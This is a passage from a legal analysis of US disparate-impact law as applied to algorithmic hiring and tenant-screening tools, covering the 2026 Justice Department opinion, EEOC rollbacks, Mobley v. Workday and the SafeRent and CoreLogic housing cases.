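Suppose the hiring example involved 1,000 Black and 1,000 white applicants. The employer tests the screen before using it and finds that it would pass 120 Black and 200 white applicants. A second model predicts performance equally well and would pass 140 and 180. The employer chooses the second model because the gap between the two groups is smaller. Neither model is given anyone's race, and each passes 320 people. But at least 20 white applicants who would have passed the first screen fail the second.

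Gaiser would call this choice intentional discrimination. He writes that even neutral actions qualify "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance", and that the victims are members of the group whose share falls. He relies partly on Justice Samuel Alito's 2024 dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a Virginia magnet school's admissions policy. The policy was neutral on its face, but its challengers said the school board had adopted it to change the school's racial makeup. That dissent is not law, and in Inclusive Communities, which Gaiser cites repeatedly, Kennedy wrote that housing authorities may use race-neutral tools to foster diversity and that mere awareness of race does not doom the effort. But the Court has changed since that 2015 decision, and a majority might now side with Alito.

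The opinion also contains a tension. Gaiser accepts that an employer who refuses an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial impact may reveal a discriminatory motive. But by his own definition, an employer who adopts that alternative because of its smaller impact seems to discriminate too. He does not explain how an employer could avoid both problems. One possible answer is that an employer may remove an unjustified barrier as long as it does not aim at a particular racial balance.

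Ricci itself can be read to allow that answer. The majority said that an employer may consider, "before administering a test or practice", how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. The Harvard Law Review chapter *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI* draws two narrow readings of the case from this statement. Under the first, employers may take race into account while designing and testing a system but not after they have used it on real applicants. Under the second, they may change a system at any time for future applicants, as long as they do not upset the legitimate expectations of people it has already judged. The second reading suits AI better, because the design stage may never clearly end for an employer that takes applications all year. It also fits the facts of Ricci, where many of the firefighters had studied for months for a particular exam. Few people prepare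 for one version of a résumé model.

Neither reading is certain to prevail. Banks and colleagues warn that a court following Ricci could find discrimination when an employer retrains a model on reweighted data or switches to a less accurate model with a smaller gap. They also report that Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang expect courts to treat most methods of making algorithms fairer as forms of affirmative action. Pauline Kim disagrees, arguing that correcting a model with race in mind does not classify any individual by race and so should not trigger strict scrutiny.

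Kim's answer is strongest when the gap merely helps an employer find a mistake. Suppose an audit by race leads the employer to a factor that lowers Black applicants' scores but doesn't predict job performance. Removing it makes the screen more accurate for everyone, and the employer would have good reason to do so even if no one had compared results by race. White applicants who passed only because of the mistake were not entitled to that advantage.

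The case is harder when narrowing the gap reduces accuracy. Suppose 200 of the white applicants and 120 of the Black applicants would do the job well, on a fair measure of performance. A perfect screen would pass only those people, which would reproduce the original gap. To pass 160 from each group, the employer would have to pass at least 40 Black applicants who would do badly and reject at least 40 white applicants who would do well. Banks and colleagues point out that removing the barriers of the civil rights era often improved both fairness and accuracy. They add that the two can conflict when a model accurately reflects existing inequality. Other researchers have found the conflict negligible in some real systems, so an employer should measure the trade-off rather than assume it exists.

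Adjusting results directly is riskier still. In 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that its algorithms showed housing ads for mostly Black areas disproportionately to Black users and ads for mostly white areas disproportionately to white users. Meta settled by agreeing to add a second algorithm that rebalances who sees the ads. The Harvard Law Review chapter presents this as a model of how the law can correct biased results. But a system that keeps adjusting results toward a group target looks much like the racial balancing the department condemned in its 2026 opinion.

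Choosing between two equally accurate models falls between these cases. The employer considers race in making the choice, but its rule does not treat any applicant according to race, and the statute's search for less discriminatory alternatives depends on someone comparing group results. Under current law, that choice should be permissible, particularly before the screen is in use, but it still carries risk. Lucas told NPR, in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026), that demographic data crosses the line if it motivates an employer's decision "in whole or in part". An employer who hears that from the head of the enforcement agency may decide it is safest not to test its model by race at all.

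### What changed in law and enforcement

In April 2025, before the Justice Department issued its opinion, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to end the use of disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". Banks and colleagues note that the order also directs agencies to reconsider pending cases and existing settlements, and to explore whether federal law can override state protections. An executive order can set agencies' priorities but cannot repeal a statute.

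In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its own rules against disparate impact under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers organizations receiving federal money. The change mattered more than it would have in employment because private people have been unable to sue over disparate impact under Title VI since Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), which left enforcement to the agencies. If a police department funded by the Justice Department used software whose errors fell mostly on Black residents, neither the residents nor the Justice Department could now rely on those rules.

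The EEOC removed its 2023 guidance on AI hiring tools from its website in January 2025. It moved faster after the OLC opinion. On June 29, 2026, it rescinded the 1979 affirmative action guidelines, and employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defense, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). In October the agency voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). Gaiser had criticized similar advice about background checks. The agency also sent the White House a proposal to rescind the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

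The OLC issued a similar opinion on credit discrimination three days after the one on Title VII. In August the Federal Trade Commission also gave up disparate-impact cases, arguing that they effectively make companies base decisions on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

Lawyers disagree about which federal agencies the Title VII opinion binds. National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) says it binds all of them, while *The Death of Disparate Impact*, from the law firm Epstein Becker Green, says it binds only the EEOC, which asked for it. Executive agencies customarily follow the OLC's advice, so few are likely to test whether the opinion binds them. On either view, it does not bind courts. Gaiser cites Loper Bright v. Raimondo, a 2024 ruling, for the point that an agency's reading of a statute is permissible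 only if it is the best one. Under the same ruling, judges decide for themselves which reading is best, so they need not accept his.

Private suits therefore continue. A worker must normally file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but she can go to court even if the agency declines to pursue it. Zheliabovskii (2026) notes in *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* that the opinion leaves this private right in place. But the worker loses the EEOC's help. The agency can demand an employer's records before anyone files a lawsuit, while a private plaintiff usually has to get past a motion to dismiss before she can demand them. That difference matters most when the evidence is inside a vendor's model.

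Employers can still make Gaiser's arguments in court, and the law firm Crowell & Moring expects them to, according to *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A judge could accept his reading of the statute, reject it as contrary to Griggs and the 1991 Act, or decide a case on its facts without ruling on it. When Banks and colleagues wrote in September 2026, the Supreme Court's recent rulings had narrowed effects claims in voting cases but had not expressly changed Title VII law.

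The OLC has no authority over state law, so states can keep enforcing their own disparate-impact rules and their newer rules on AI. Those rules are more vulnerable to the constitutional argument, because the equal-protection guarantee also binds states. The Harvard Law Review chapter surveyed 75 state and federal bills on AI discrimination and found that about 82% regulated systems by their results, typically by requiring tests or audits. A ruling that forbade liability for effects might still allow a duty to test and disclose, but it would threaten any duty to change a system because of its test results.

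## Mobley v. Workday: one hiring tool, many employers

The leading private suit over an AI hiring tool began in February 2023, when Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen job applications. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that use Workday's screening tools and was rejected every time.

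*Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024), an order by Rita Lin, the federal judge in California hearing the case, describes some of Mobley's rejections. He applied to Hewlett Packard for a job with the same requirements as the contract job he was already doing there, and the company rejected him the next month. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and had a rejection by 1:50 a.m.

Mobley sued only Workday, the vendor, and not Hewlett Packard, Unum or any other employer that deployed its tool. Any one employer's decision to turn him down proves very little. The pattern he complained of ran across many employers, all of which used Workday. Suing Workday brought the whole pattern into one case, but he also had to explain how a company that had never considered hiring him could be liable for his not getting a job.

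### Workday as the employers' legal agent

Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the discrimination statutes did not cover it. Mobley had sued under Title VII, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act, each of which defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. On July 12, 2024, Judge Lin ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss. She assumed Mobley's factual allegations were true and held that Workday could be a legal agent of its customers.

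Her test was whether the employers had handed over a function that employers traditionally perform. A federal appeals court had applied similar reasoning in 1982 to an outside administrator that used tables favoring men to calculate retirement benefits. Rejecting applicants and choosing whom to interview are clearly traditional employer functions. Workday's website had advertised that its software could save time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward", and a rejection at 1:50 a.m. made it plausible that no person had been involved.

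Lin saw no reason to treat software differently from a person. The statutes make no such distinction, and earlier courts had looked at what job the employer delegated, not how the other party did it. She pointed out that, on Workday's view, the benefits administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that paid women less, instead of doing the calculations itself.

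She did not extend this to all software. If an employer sorts workers by birth date in a spreadsheet and filters out everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's legal agent, because the employer made the choice and the program only carried it out. An email provider that delivers rejections is not the employer's agent either. Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, helped decide who advanced. Many hiring products combine a filter the employer sets with a model that evaluates everyone who passes it, so a court may have to work out which part rejected a particular applicant.

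At the hearing, Lin had asked about a vendor that secretly built a tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer agreed that employers who knew nothing about it could not be liable for intentional discrimination, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor could be, as a legal agent. The example is less persuasive for disparate impact, because under Griggs an employer can be liable for using a tool whether or not it knows what the tool does. But Lin's broader concern, that companies could escape liability by saying they had handed hiring over to someone else or to AI, applies to both kinds of claim. Her position is the no-excuse reading of the responsible act, and her ruling adds the vendor as a possible defendant without releasing the employer.

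Mobley also argued that Workday was an employment agency, which the statutes cover too. Lin dismissed this claim for good because an agency finds workers for employers, and Mobley had found the job advertisements himself and reached Workday's platform only after deciding to apply.

She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley said Workday knew about its tools' effects, but under appeals court precedent such knowledge is not enough to show intent. He may ask to restore these claims if evidence of intent emerges.

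The disparate-impact claims survived on thin evidence. Lin compared Mobley's rejections to those of 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics who had all failed at one employer. The comparison is generous to Mobley, because his applications share one résumé, and any weakness in it could affect them all. The run of rejections is also not necessarily surprising. If each application had a 5% chance of success, independent of the others, 100 straight failures would happen about once in 170 tries. At a 2% chance, they would happen about once in eight. Even a very unlikely run would not show whether the cause was Mobley's race, his age, his health or something else about him.

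Lin had other allegations to consider, including biased training data and personality tests on which people with depression tend to do worse. Letting the case go ahead was reasonable, because a complaint only has to be plausible and an applicant has no access to a vendor's figures before suing. To win, Mobley will need evidence of how the tools treat whole groups of applicants.

### Whether the theory depends on the EEOC

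The EEOC backed Mobley against the motion to dismiss, citing AI guidance it later deleted, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* recounts. Vendor liability would now be harder to defend if it rested on the EEOC's view of the law, especially since *Loper Bright* freed judges from deferring to agencies.

Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that the theory rests on the common law, the rules judges have built up through their decisions. Congress did not define "agent" in Title VII. In Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden (1992), the Supreme Court held that when Congress uses a term with a settled common-law meaning, courts should presume it intended that meaning. Under Loper Bright, judges must find a statute's best reading with the ordinary tools of interpretation, and Darden's presumption is one of those tools. The theory therefore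 survives the loss of the guidance. Chang adds that neither Mobley's complaint nor Lin's orders relied on deference to the EEOC.

That much is convincing, but it helps Mobley only if Workday fits the common-law definition of an agent. Chang takes the definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the case law. Both the employer and the other party must agree to the arrangement, and the other party must act on the employer's behalf and under its control. Control is difficult to show because employers cannot inspect Workday's model or supervise it as it works, so Workday may look more like an independent supplier than a legal agent.

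Chang replies that an employer needs only the right to control, whether or not it uses that right. Under the Restatement, someone can be a legal agent even if the principal has no say over their professional judgment. An employer that uses Workday gives up the moment-to-moment screening, but it can still switch features off or reconfigure them, audit the results, overrule individual decisions and cancel the contract.

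The right to cancel is weak evidence of control, since any customer can drop a supplier. The power to change settings and overrule decisions is better evidence, because it is closer to what the Restatement describes, a right to give instructions during the relationship. But the more an employer configures the tool, the more Workday resembles the maker of the spreadsheet. Lin herself relied on Workday's independence to distinguish an earlier appeals court ruling that had protected individual supervisors from personal liability. That ruling rested partly on the close control employers already have over supervisors, and she noted that Workday's customers did not seem to have that kind of control over its tools.

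Workday must therefore be under enough control to be a legal agent and independent enough to make the choices itself. These conditions are compatible, since lawyers and brokers are legal agents who use considerable judgment. But Lin based her ruling on the statutes' wording and the delegation cases, without working through the Restatement's control requirement. A higher court could apply that requirement and disagree with her.

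Chang also cites California regulations from October 2025 that define a legal agent to include anyone who exercises an employer's traditional function, even through an automated system. Chang considers the agreement between Lin, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers strong evidence, on the grounds that the three worked independently. But the regulators finished their text after Lin's order, and Mobley's lawyers had every reason to adopt her reasoning, so the three were hardly independent. The regulations matter as California law but add little to the argument about federal law.

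The essay is more useful on where vendor liability stops. Chang's test is how much weight the software's result carries in practice. The vendor is a legal agent if recruiters could reject its recommendations but almost never do, but not if they treat a score as one consideration among several. An employer that downloads a freely available model and runs it in-house bears any liability alone, because the model's developer never agreed to do anything for it. Lawyers suing another vendor, Eightfold AI, in January 2026 avoided the question of agency by relying on consumer-reporting laws. Chang attributes that choice to Eightfold's product, which recommends candidates to recruiters but does not reject anyone automatically.

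Chang argues that such liability would not cripple software companies, because staffing agencies have lived with it for decades and vendors and employers can divide the cost by contract. But dividing the cost does not give the employer any way to know what the model is doing, and this lack of knowledge has since become a central problem in the case.

### A "unified policy" across employers

In 2025 Mobley asked to bring the age claim as a collective action, which people with similar claims can choose to join. Four other applicants over 40 supported him, each reporting hundreds of applications and almost no success. Lin granted the request on May 16 in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). She found the applicants similar enough because, under what she called a "unified policy", the same AI recommendation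 system had allegedly evaluated all of them. Their claims all raise the question of whether that system disadvantages people over 40.

Workday objected that there was no single policy, because each employer decides whether to turn the AI features on and what to do with the results. Lin responded by limiting the collective to applicants whom the AI had assessed. They had to have received something less than a recommendation, and the employer had to have seen that result, unless the software had rejected them automatically. This excluded anyone screened out only by an employer's own criteria.

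Workday also said it did not recommend anyone. But its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin thought a "low" could count as a refusal to recommend, and left the parties to work out which ratings should count.

She was also not persuaded that differences between employers ruled out a joint case. She wrote that in most large disparate-impact cases, a policy does more harm in some parts of an organization than in others, and statistics can still show its overall effect. She quoted the passage in Dukes about biased tests.

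The members also did not have to show that they were qualified for the job. When applicants seek an order telling Workday to stop, their injury is having to compete on unequal terms, which they can suffer even if they would have been rejected anyway. Qualifications could matter later, when the court considers money for individuals. This partly helps the 880 rejected women in the hiring example, none of whom could prove that she would have passed a fair screen. They could together ask a court to end the practice, even if most of them could not prove a personal loss.

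The order's only direct effect was that eligible people would receive notice of the suit and could join it. Lin applied a lenient standard, close to the one for judging a complaint, and did not weigh the evidence on whether the system works the same way for every employer. Once the parties have gathered their evidence, Workday can argue that the system works differently from one employer to another and ask her to break up the collective. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

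Accounts of the collective's size also differ. Chang writes that it brought together about 1.1 billion "processed" applications. In the order, Lin quotes Workday's brief, which put the number of applications "rejected using Workday" during the period at 1.1 billion, so "rejected" is the right word. But the figure does not measure the collective's size, because it counts applications rather than people, and one person may send hundreds. It also includes applications from people of all ages and to employers that never turned the AI on. Lin called it a rough estimate that ignored the limits she had set. By November 2026, a little over 15,000 people had joined.

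In July 2025 Lin extended the collective to two features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought the year before. Workday said the features were a separate product built on separate technology. Lin put off until the later stage the question of whether they score applicants differently.

### Age claims, California law and a refused appeal

The age claim depends on whether job applicants can sue over disparate impact under the age statute, which is disputed. The Supreme Court has allowed employees to do so, but two federal appeals courts, each sitting as a full court, have held that applicants cannot. Workday urged Lin to follow those two courts. According to HR Dive, the company argued that Congress had tried and failed to amend the statute to cover applicants, which implied that it did not already cover them.

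Lin rejected this argument on March 6, 2026. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that Lin also rejected the argument that Loper Bright had undermined earlier rulings in applicants' favor, since courts may still agree with an agency when they find its reading correct. Even if the applicants prevail on this point, employers have an easier defense in age cases than under Title VII, because they need to show only that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age, not business necessity.

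Workday asked for permission to appeal immediately. Lin refused in July because an appeal at that point would not bring the litigation materially closer to its end (Mealey's, *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit*, 2026). The refusal keeps the case moving, but the people who joined could spend years on the age claim and then lose it if an appeals court decides that applicants cannot sue.

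The March ruling had also dismissed claims under California's employment discrimination law, because the plaintiffs had not connected them to the state. They rewrote the complaint to say that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, and on June 22 Lin let the claims proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* reports that she relied on Raines v. U.S. Healthworks, a 2023 decision of the California Supreme Court. Under Raines, a legal agent is directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the employer broke the law. In 2024, by contrast, Lin had dismissed a claim that Workday aided discrimination by its customers, partly because Mobley had not accused any particular customer of discriminating.

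The June ruling also revived a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes. The new complaint alleged that hiring algorithms can infer illness from medical leave or from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. This resembles the screen in the hiring example that penalized career breaks, except that it concerns illness rather than sex. Lin allowed the allegation, but Hughes has yet to prove it. Lin struck out another new claim, that Workday was liable as an employer because it used the same tools to hire its own staff, because she had not given the plaintiffs permission to add it.

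### Evidence split between the vendor and its customers

On May 29, 2026, Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge handling disputes over evidence, issued the ruling that may matter most for proving aggregate behavior. The plaintiffs had asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests and the data on its customers' applicants. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, reports that Beeler refused both requests.

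Beeler held that attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice, covered the tests. Workday's lawyers had selected the data, and the company said it ran the tests to get legal advice rather than for business purposes. Workday had publicly mentioned its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", but she did not think this was enough to give up the privilege.

One reason to protect such tests is that a company may decide not to test at all if it expects to have to give the results to the people suing it. But the protection also lets a vendor reassure customers that it tests for bias while keeping the results secret. Maatman and colleagues, who advise employers, conclude that companies should have lawyers direct their bias testing. If many companies follow that advice, plaintiffs will often be unable to get the best evidence about these systems. Deployers may not see it either,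 because a vendor that shares privileged results with its customers risks losing the privilege.

The plaintiffs might still do their own analysis if they had the applicants' data. Workday stores that data, but its contract says the "Customer owns all right, title and interest" in it (CDF Labor Law, 2026). A party to a lawsuit must produce only what it possesses or controls, and Beeler found that Workday had no legal right to obtain the data from its customers on demand. The contract does let Workday disclose data under a court order. Lin had cited that exception in 2025 as a reason to think Workday could identify people who should receive notice of the suit, but Beeler held that the exception did not amount to control.

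That left the employers, and the plaintiffs had already subpoenaed some of them. Some replied that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. Beeler encouraged everyone to cooperate.

If they don't, strong evidence of a disparity can be missed. Suppose ten employers use the same screen, and at each one it passes 12 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men. As in the smaller version of the hiring example, chance could easily explain that gap, so an employer that checked its own figures carefully could reasonably decide that they proved nothing. Together, the ten employers have the totals of the full example, which chance would almost never produce, but only someone with all ten sets of figures would see this.

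Combining totals across employers can also mislead. Suppose 100 older and 900 younger people apply to one employer, which passes half of each group. Another employer receives 900 older and 100 younger applicants and passes a tenth of each group. Across both employers, 14% of older applicants pass, compared with 46% of younger ones, although neither employer treats anyone differently because of age. To avoid this mistake, an expert has to compare applicants within each employer, and preferably within each job, before combining the results. That requires each applicant's age, score and the job they applied for, and the obvious place to find this information is the employers' data. Workday is right that differences among its customers could distort the overall figures, but it did not have to produce the data that would settle the matter.

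Beeler did order Workday to hand over reports on its own workforce, including the annual figures on race and sex that the EEOC has since voted to stop requiring. She thought the reports were relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring. They are a poor substitute for applicants' data because they describe one company's employees, not the applicants its software rejected, and figures on race and sex don't help with the age claim.

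An earlier order in the case adds to the uncertainty (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). Mobley asked which groups the people in Workday's bias evaluation data belonged to. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and the court accepted this. Without that data, it is unclear how Workday could have compared groups, unless it estimated people's race, sex or age from other details.

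The shortage of evidence now affects whether the applicants can keep suing as a group. By September 2026 the plaintiffs were also seeking a class action, according to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). On November 10 Workday opposed that request and asked Lin to break up the age collective. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer sets them up itself. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the collective.

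The objection about separate features has some merit. If Candidate Skills Match and the HiredScore tools work differently, a flaw in one is weak evidence of a flaw in the others, and Lin may have to divide the case by feature. The complaint about missing scores is less convincing, because Workday acknowledged in 2025 that it could look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer agreed. Lin will hear the motion to break up the collective on March 9, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). If Workday wins, applicants who continue will have to proceed individually, each with only her own rejections as evidence of how the software treats everyone else.

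## SafeRent and CoreLogic: who decides when software screens tenants

Workday's defense is that its customers make the decisions. A tenant-screening company has already used the same defense in two housing suits, with different results. Under its old name, CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, it won a trial in Connecticut in 2023 and an appeal in February 2026. Under its present name, SafeRent Solutions, it failed to get a Massachusetts suit dismissed and later settled for about $2.3 million.

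Both suits relied on the Fair Housing Act, which allows disparate-impact claims under Inclusive Communities. The act makes it illegal to refuse to rent or "otherwise make unavailable or deny" a home because of race or national origin. Unlike Title VII, it does not limit claims to particular kinds of defendant. A rejected tenant therefore has to show that the vendor made the home unavailable, but not that it was the landlord's legal agent, as Mobley must show with Workday.

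### The SafeRent Score and the landlord's cutoff

In spring 2021 Mary Louis, a Black woman with a federal housing voucher that paid about 69% of her rent, applied for an apartment in Malden, Massachusetts. The manager, Metropolitan Management Group, refused her because her SafeRent Score was too low. She offered references from landlords and employers, but Metropolitan replied that it did not accept appeals and "cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening". She had to take another apartment that cost $200 more a month.

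This account comes from *Memorandum and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Kelley, 2023), in which Angel Kelley, a federal judge in Massachusetts, assumed that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. SafeRent's score runs from 200 to 800 and is supposed to predict how well an applicant will keep to a lease. The formula combined credit history, bankruptcies, overdue accounts, payment records and evictions, but left out vouchers. On a rent of $1,500, a voucher like Louis's would pay the landlord $1,035 directly, and the tenant would pay the other $465. A score that ignores this may overstate the landlord's risk, although a tenant can still fail to pay her share or damage the apartment.

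Each landlord chose the minimum score it would accept. SafeRent compared the applicant's score with that minimum and reported accept, decline or accept with conditions. A landlord with a minimum of 500 would turn away an applicant who scored 480, while one with a minimum of 450 would take her, so a refusal depended on both SafeRent's formula and the landlord's minimum. But landlords could not change the formula or find out how much weight it gave to each factor, so Metropolitan chose its minimum without knowing exactly what the score measured.

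Another landlord rejected the second plaintiff, Monica Douglas, because of her score, but accepted her after she appealed with a housing group's help. This suggests that when Metropolitan said it "cannot" override the result, it was describing its own policy, not a limit of the software.

SafeRent argued that it was not a landlord and made no housing decisions. Kelley answered that the act concerns the consequences of a defendant's actions. The plaintiffs alleged that SafeRent alone controlled the scoring, marketed it as a way to "automate human judgment" and gave landlords a result that they treated as final. Kelley found this enough to suggest that SafeRent effectively decided who could rent. Massachusetts discrimination law also forbids helping someone else to discriminate, which gave the claims under that law a further basis. Kelley dismissed only the consumer-protection claims.

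The landlord, Metropolitan Management Group (2022), argued instead that the law lets landlords consider credit history, and that Louis had no figures showing that it rejected Black, Hispanic or voucher-holding applicants more often than others. Kelley let her rely on national figures. The median credit score was 725 for white consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 612 for Black consumers, and the shares with subprime scores were 18.3%, 31.5% and 45.1%, respectively. If a landlord's applicants matched those figures and it rejected everyone with a subprime score, it would accept 54.9% of Black applicants and 81.7% of white ones, a ratio of 0.67. For Hispanic applicants the ratio would be 0.84, just above the four-fifths benchmark.

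Metropolitan's applicants may not have matched the figures for the whole population. The plaintiffs wanted to represent Black and Hispanic people with vouchers. White people with vouchers also have low incomes, so the racial gap in credit scores may be smaller among voucher holders. At a trial, Louis would probably have needed figures on people who had actually applied. Kelley was right not to require those figures before Louis could obtain the landlord's records, and not to penalize Louis for not knowing weights that SafeRent kept secret.

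Metropolitan also objected that Louis was blaming it for society's inequalities. Kelley replied that the defendants "decided to rely on those inequities" when they provided and used the score. Duke Power had similarly chosen to require a diploma, though it had not created North Carolina's segregated schools. Kennedy's robust-causality rule does not bar such a claim, because the relevant disparity was in who got an apartment, and a landlord's screening policy can create that disparity even if the landlord did not help create the gap in credit scores.

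The case settled before trial. Kelley gave final approval to the $2.275 million settlement on November 20, 2024, according to *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a page by Cohen Milstein, one of the firms that represented the plaintiffs. For five years, SafeRent may not include a score, or an accept-or-decline recommendation based on one, in reports on applicants with vouchers. Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024) reports that a landlord must certify that an applicant has no voucher before getting a score. Greater Boston Legal Services' *Rental Applicants Using Housing Vouchers Settle Ground-Breaking Discrimination Class Action Against SafeRent* (2024) adds that landlords are to judge voucher holders on their full records, and that an independent organization acceptable to the plaintiffs must validate any new score.

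The settlement set no legal precedent, although the plaintiffs' lawyers called it "precedent-setting". No court had found that SafeRent broke the law when it agreed to these terms, and Kelley's *Order Certifying Class for Settlement Purposes* (2024) certified the classes of rejected tenants "for settlement purposes only". Her 2023 ruling decided only that the allegations, if true, would amount to a claim. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Final Approval Order* (2024) shows that the settlement was with SafeRent alone. Only Louis had sued Metropolitan, on her own behalf, and the settlement left open whether a landlord may lawfully reject tenants based on a score it does not understand.

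### CrimSAFE and the landlord's settings

Six days before Kelley's ruling, Vanessa Bryant, a federal judge in Connecticut, ruled for the same company after a ten-day trial about CrimSAFE, another of its products. CrimSAFE searches a database of more than half a billion criminal records. *Memorandum of Decision and Order* (Bryant, 2023) describes how landlords set it up. They fill in a grid with rows for 36 kinds of offense and columns for felony convictions, other convictions, felony charges and other charges. In each box, they enter how many years back a record should count. The limit is 99 years for a conviction and seven for a charge, whether or not the charge led to a conviction.

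CrimSAFE then reports only the records that fall within those settings. Unlike the SafeRent Score, it does not try to predict anyone's behavior, and it can help applicants with old or minor records. An unfiltered search found criminal records for 14% of applicants, while CrimSAFE reported them for 6% of the same group.

Carmen Arroyo lived in a Connecticut building managed by WinnResidential, a national company. In April 2016 she applied to have her son Mikhail, who could not walk or talk after an accident, move from a nursing home into an apartment with her. CrimSAFE returned the message "Record(s) Found", with instructions to verify that the records were his and to follow the landlord's own screening policies. The on-site manager could not check because WinnResidential had turned off local staff's access to the records. An executive testified that the company feared leasing commissions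 would influence local staff. The manager told Arroyo that the application had failed and gave her CoreLogic's phone number on a sticky note.

The record was a pending shoplifting charge, which a Pennsylvania court later withdrew. WinnResidential did not accept Mikhail until June 2017, more than a year after refusing him.

WinnResidential had reason to question its settings. Three weeks before it turned Mikhail down, the federal housing department, HUD, had advised landlords that they could not justify excluding people over arrests that had not led to convictions. CoreLogic emailed this advice to its customers, and a WinnResidential vice president confirmed receiving it ten days before the refusal.

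WinnResidential wrote in its refusal letter, which Arroyo never received, that CoreLogic "did not make the decision". But when she complained to a state agency, WinnResidential said it did not know the facts behind the criminal findings and relied on CoreLogic's results to make its decisions. WinnResidential's executives had access to the full records throughout.

Bryant found that the landlord decided which records mattered, who saw them, how to review them and whether to accept the applicant. But in 2015 CoreLogic had told potential customers that CrimSAFE delivered "an accept/decline leasing decision", and in 2019 it suggested that WinnResidential "possibly increase" its settings if it was having trouble with crime. Bryant gave more weight to CoreLogic's later marketing, its training and its contracts, which left legal compliance to the landlord.

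### The Second Circuit's ruling

On February 20, 2026, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the result in *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) but changed the reasoning. Bryant had first asked whether the Fair Housing Act applied to CoreLogic at all. Judge Steven Menashi wrote that the act excludes no type of defendant, and that courts had long accepted that banks, towns and real estate agents could be liable. The right question was whether CoreLogic had caused the refusal, which a plaintiff must prove in the first step of a disparate-impact case.

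In Bank of America v. Miami (2017), the Supreme Court held that the act requires a direct connection between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Foreseeable harm is not enough, and liability generally does not go "beyond the first step" after the conduct. In the CrimSAFE case, CoreLogic supplied the software, but WinnResidential chose the settings, decided who could see the records and turned Mikhail down. Because the landlord's decisions came between the software and the refusal, the court in that case held that CoreLogic was not liable.

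Arroyo argued that CoreLogic should be liable if CrimSAFE made housing harder to get. Menashi thought this standard would cover far too much, since many people's actions affect the housing market. Arroyo also argued that CoreLogic could have stopped landlords from screening on old records or on charges without convictions. Menashi replied that federal law lets screening companies report charges less than seven years old, and that a company does not violate the housing act merely by making lawful information available. CoreLogic had not kept the records from local staff, because CrimSAFE showed them to every user unless the landlord changed the setting.

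Her last argument came from Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), where the Supreme Court held that an employer could be liable after an executive fired someone based on a biased supervisor's complaints. Menashi read that rule to apply when the decision-maker is "a mere conduit" for someone else. WinnResidential was not a conduit, because it was applying its own policies.

The federal government had supported Arroyo in 2023. In their *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae*, Smith, Samberg-Champion and colleagues argued that control over the final decision is relevant but should not be decisive. They compared screening companies to home insurers. Courts have held that an insurer who refuses coverage can make a home unavailable, because the buyer cannot get a loan without insurance, even though the lender could stop requiring it at any time. They also pointed out that CoreLogic would have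 little to sell if its reports did not influence landlords.

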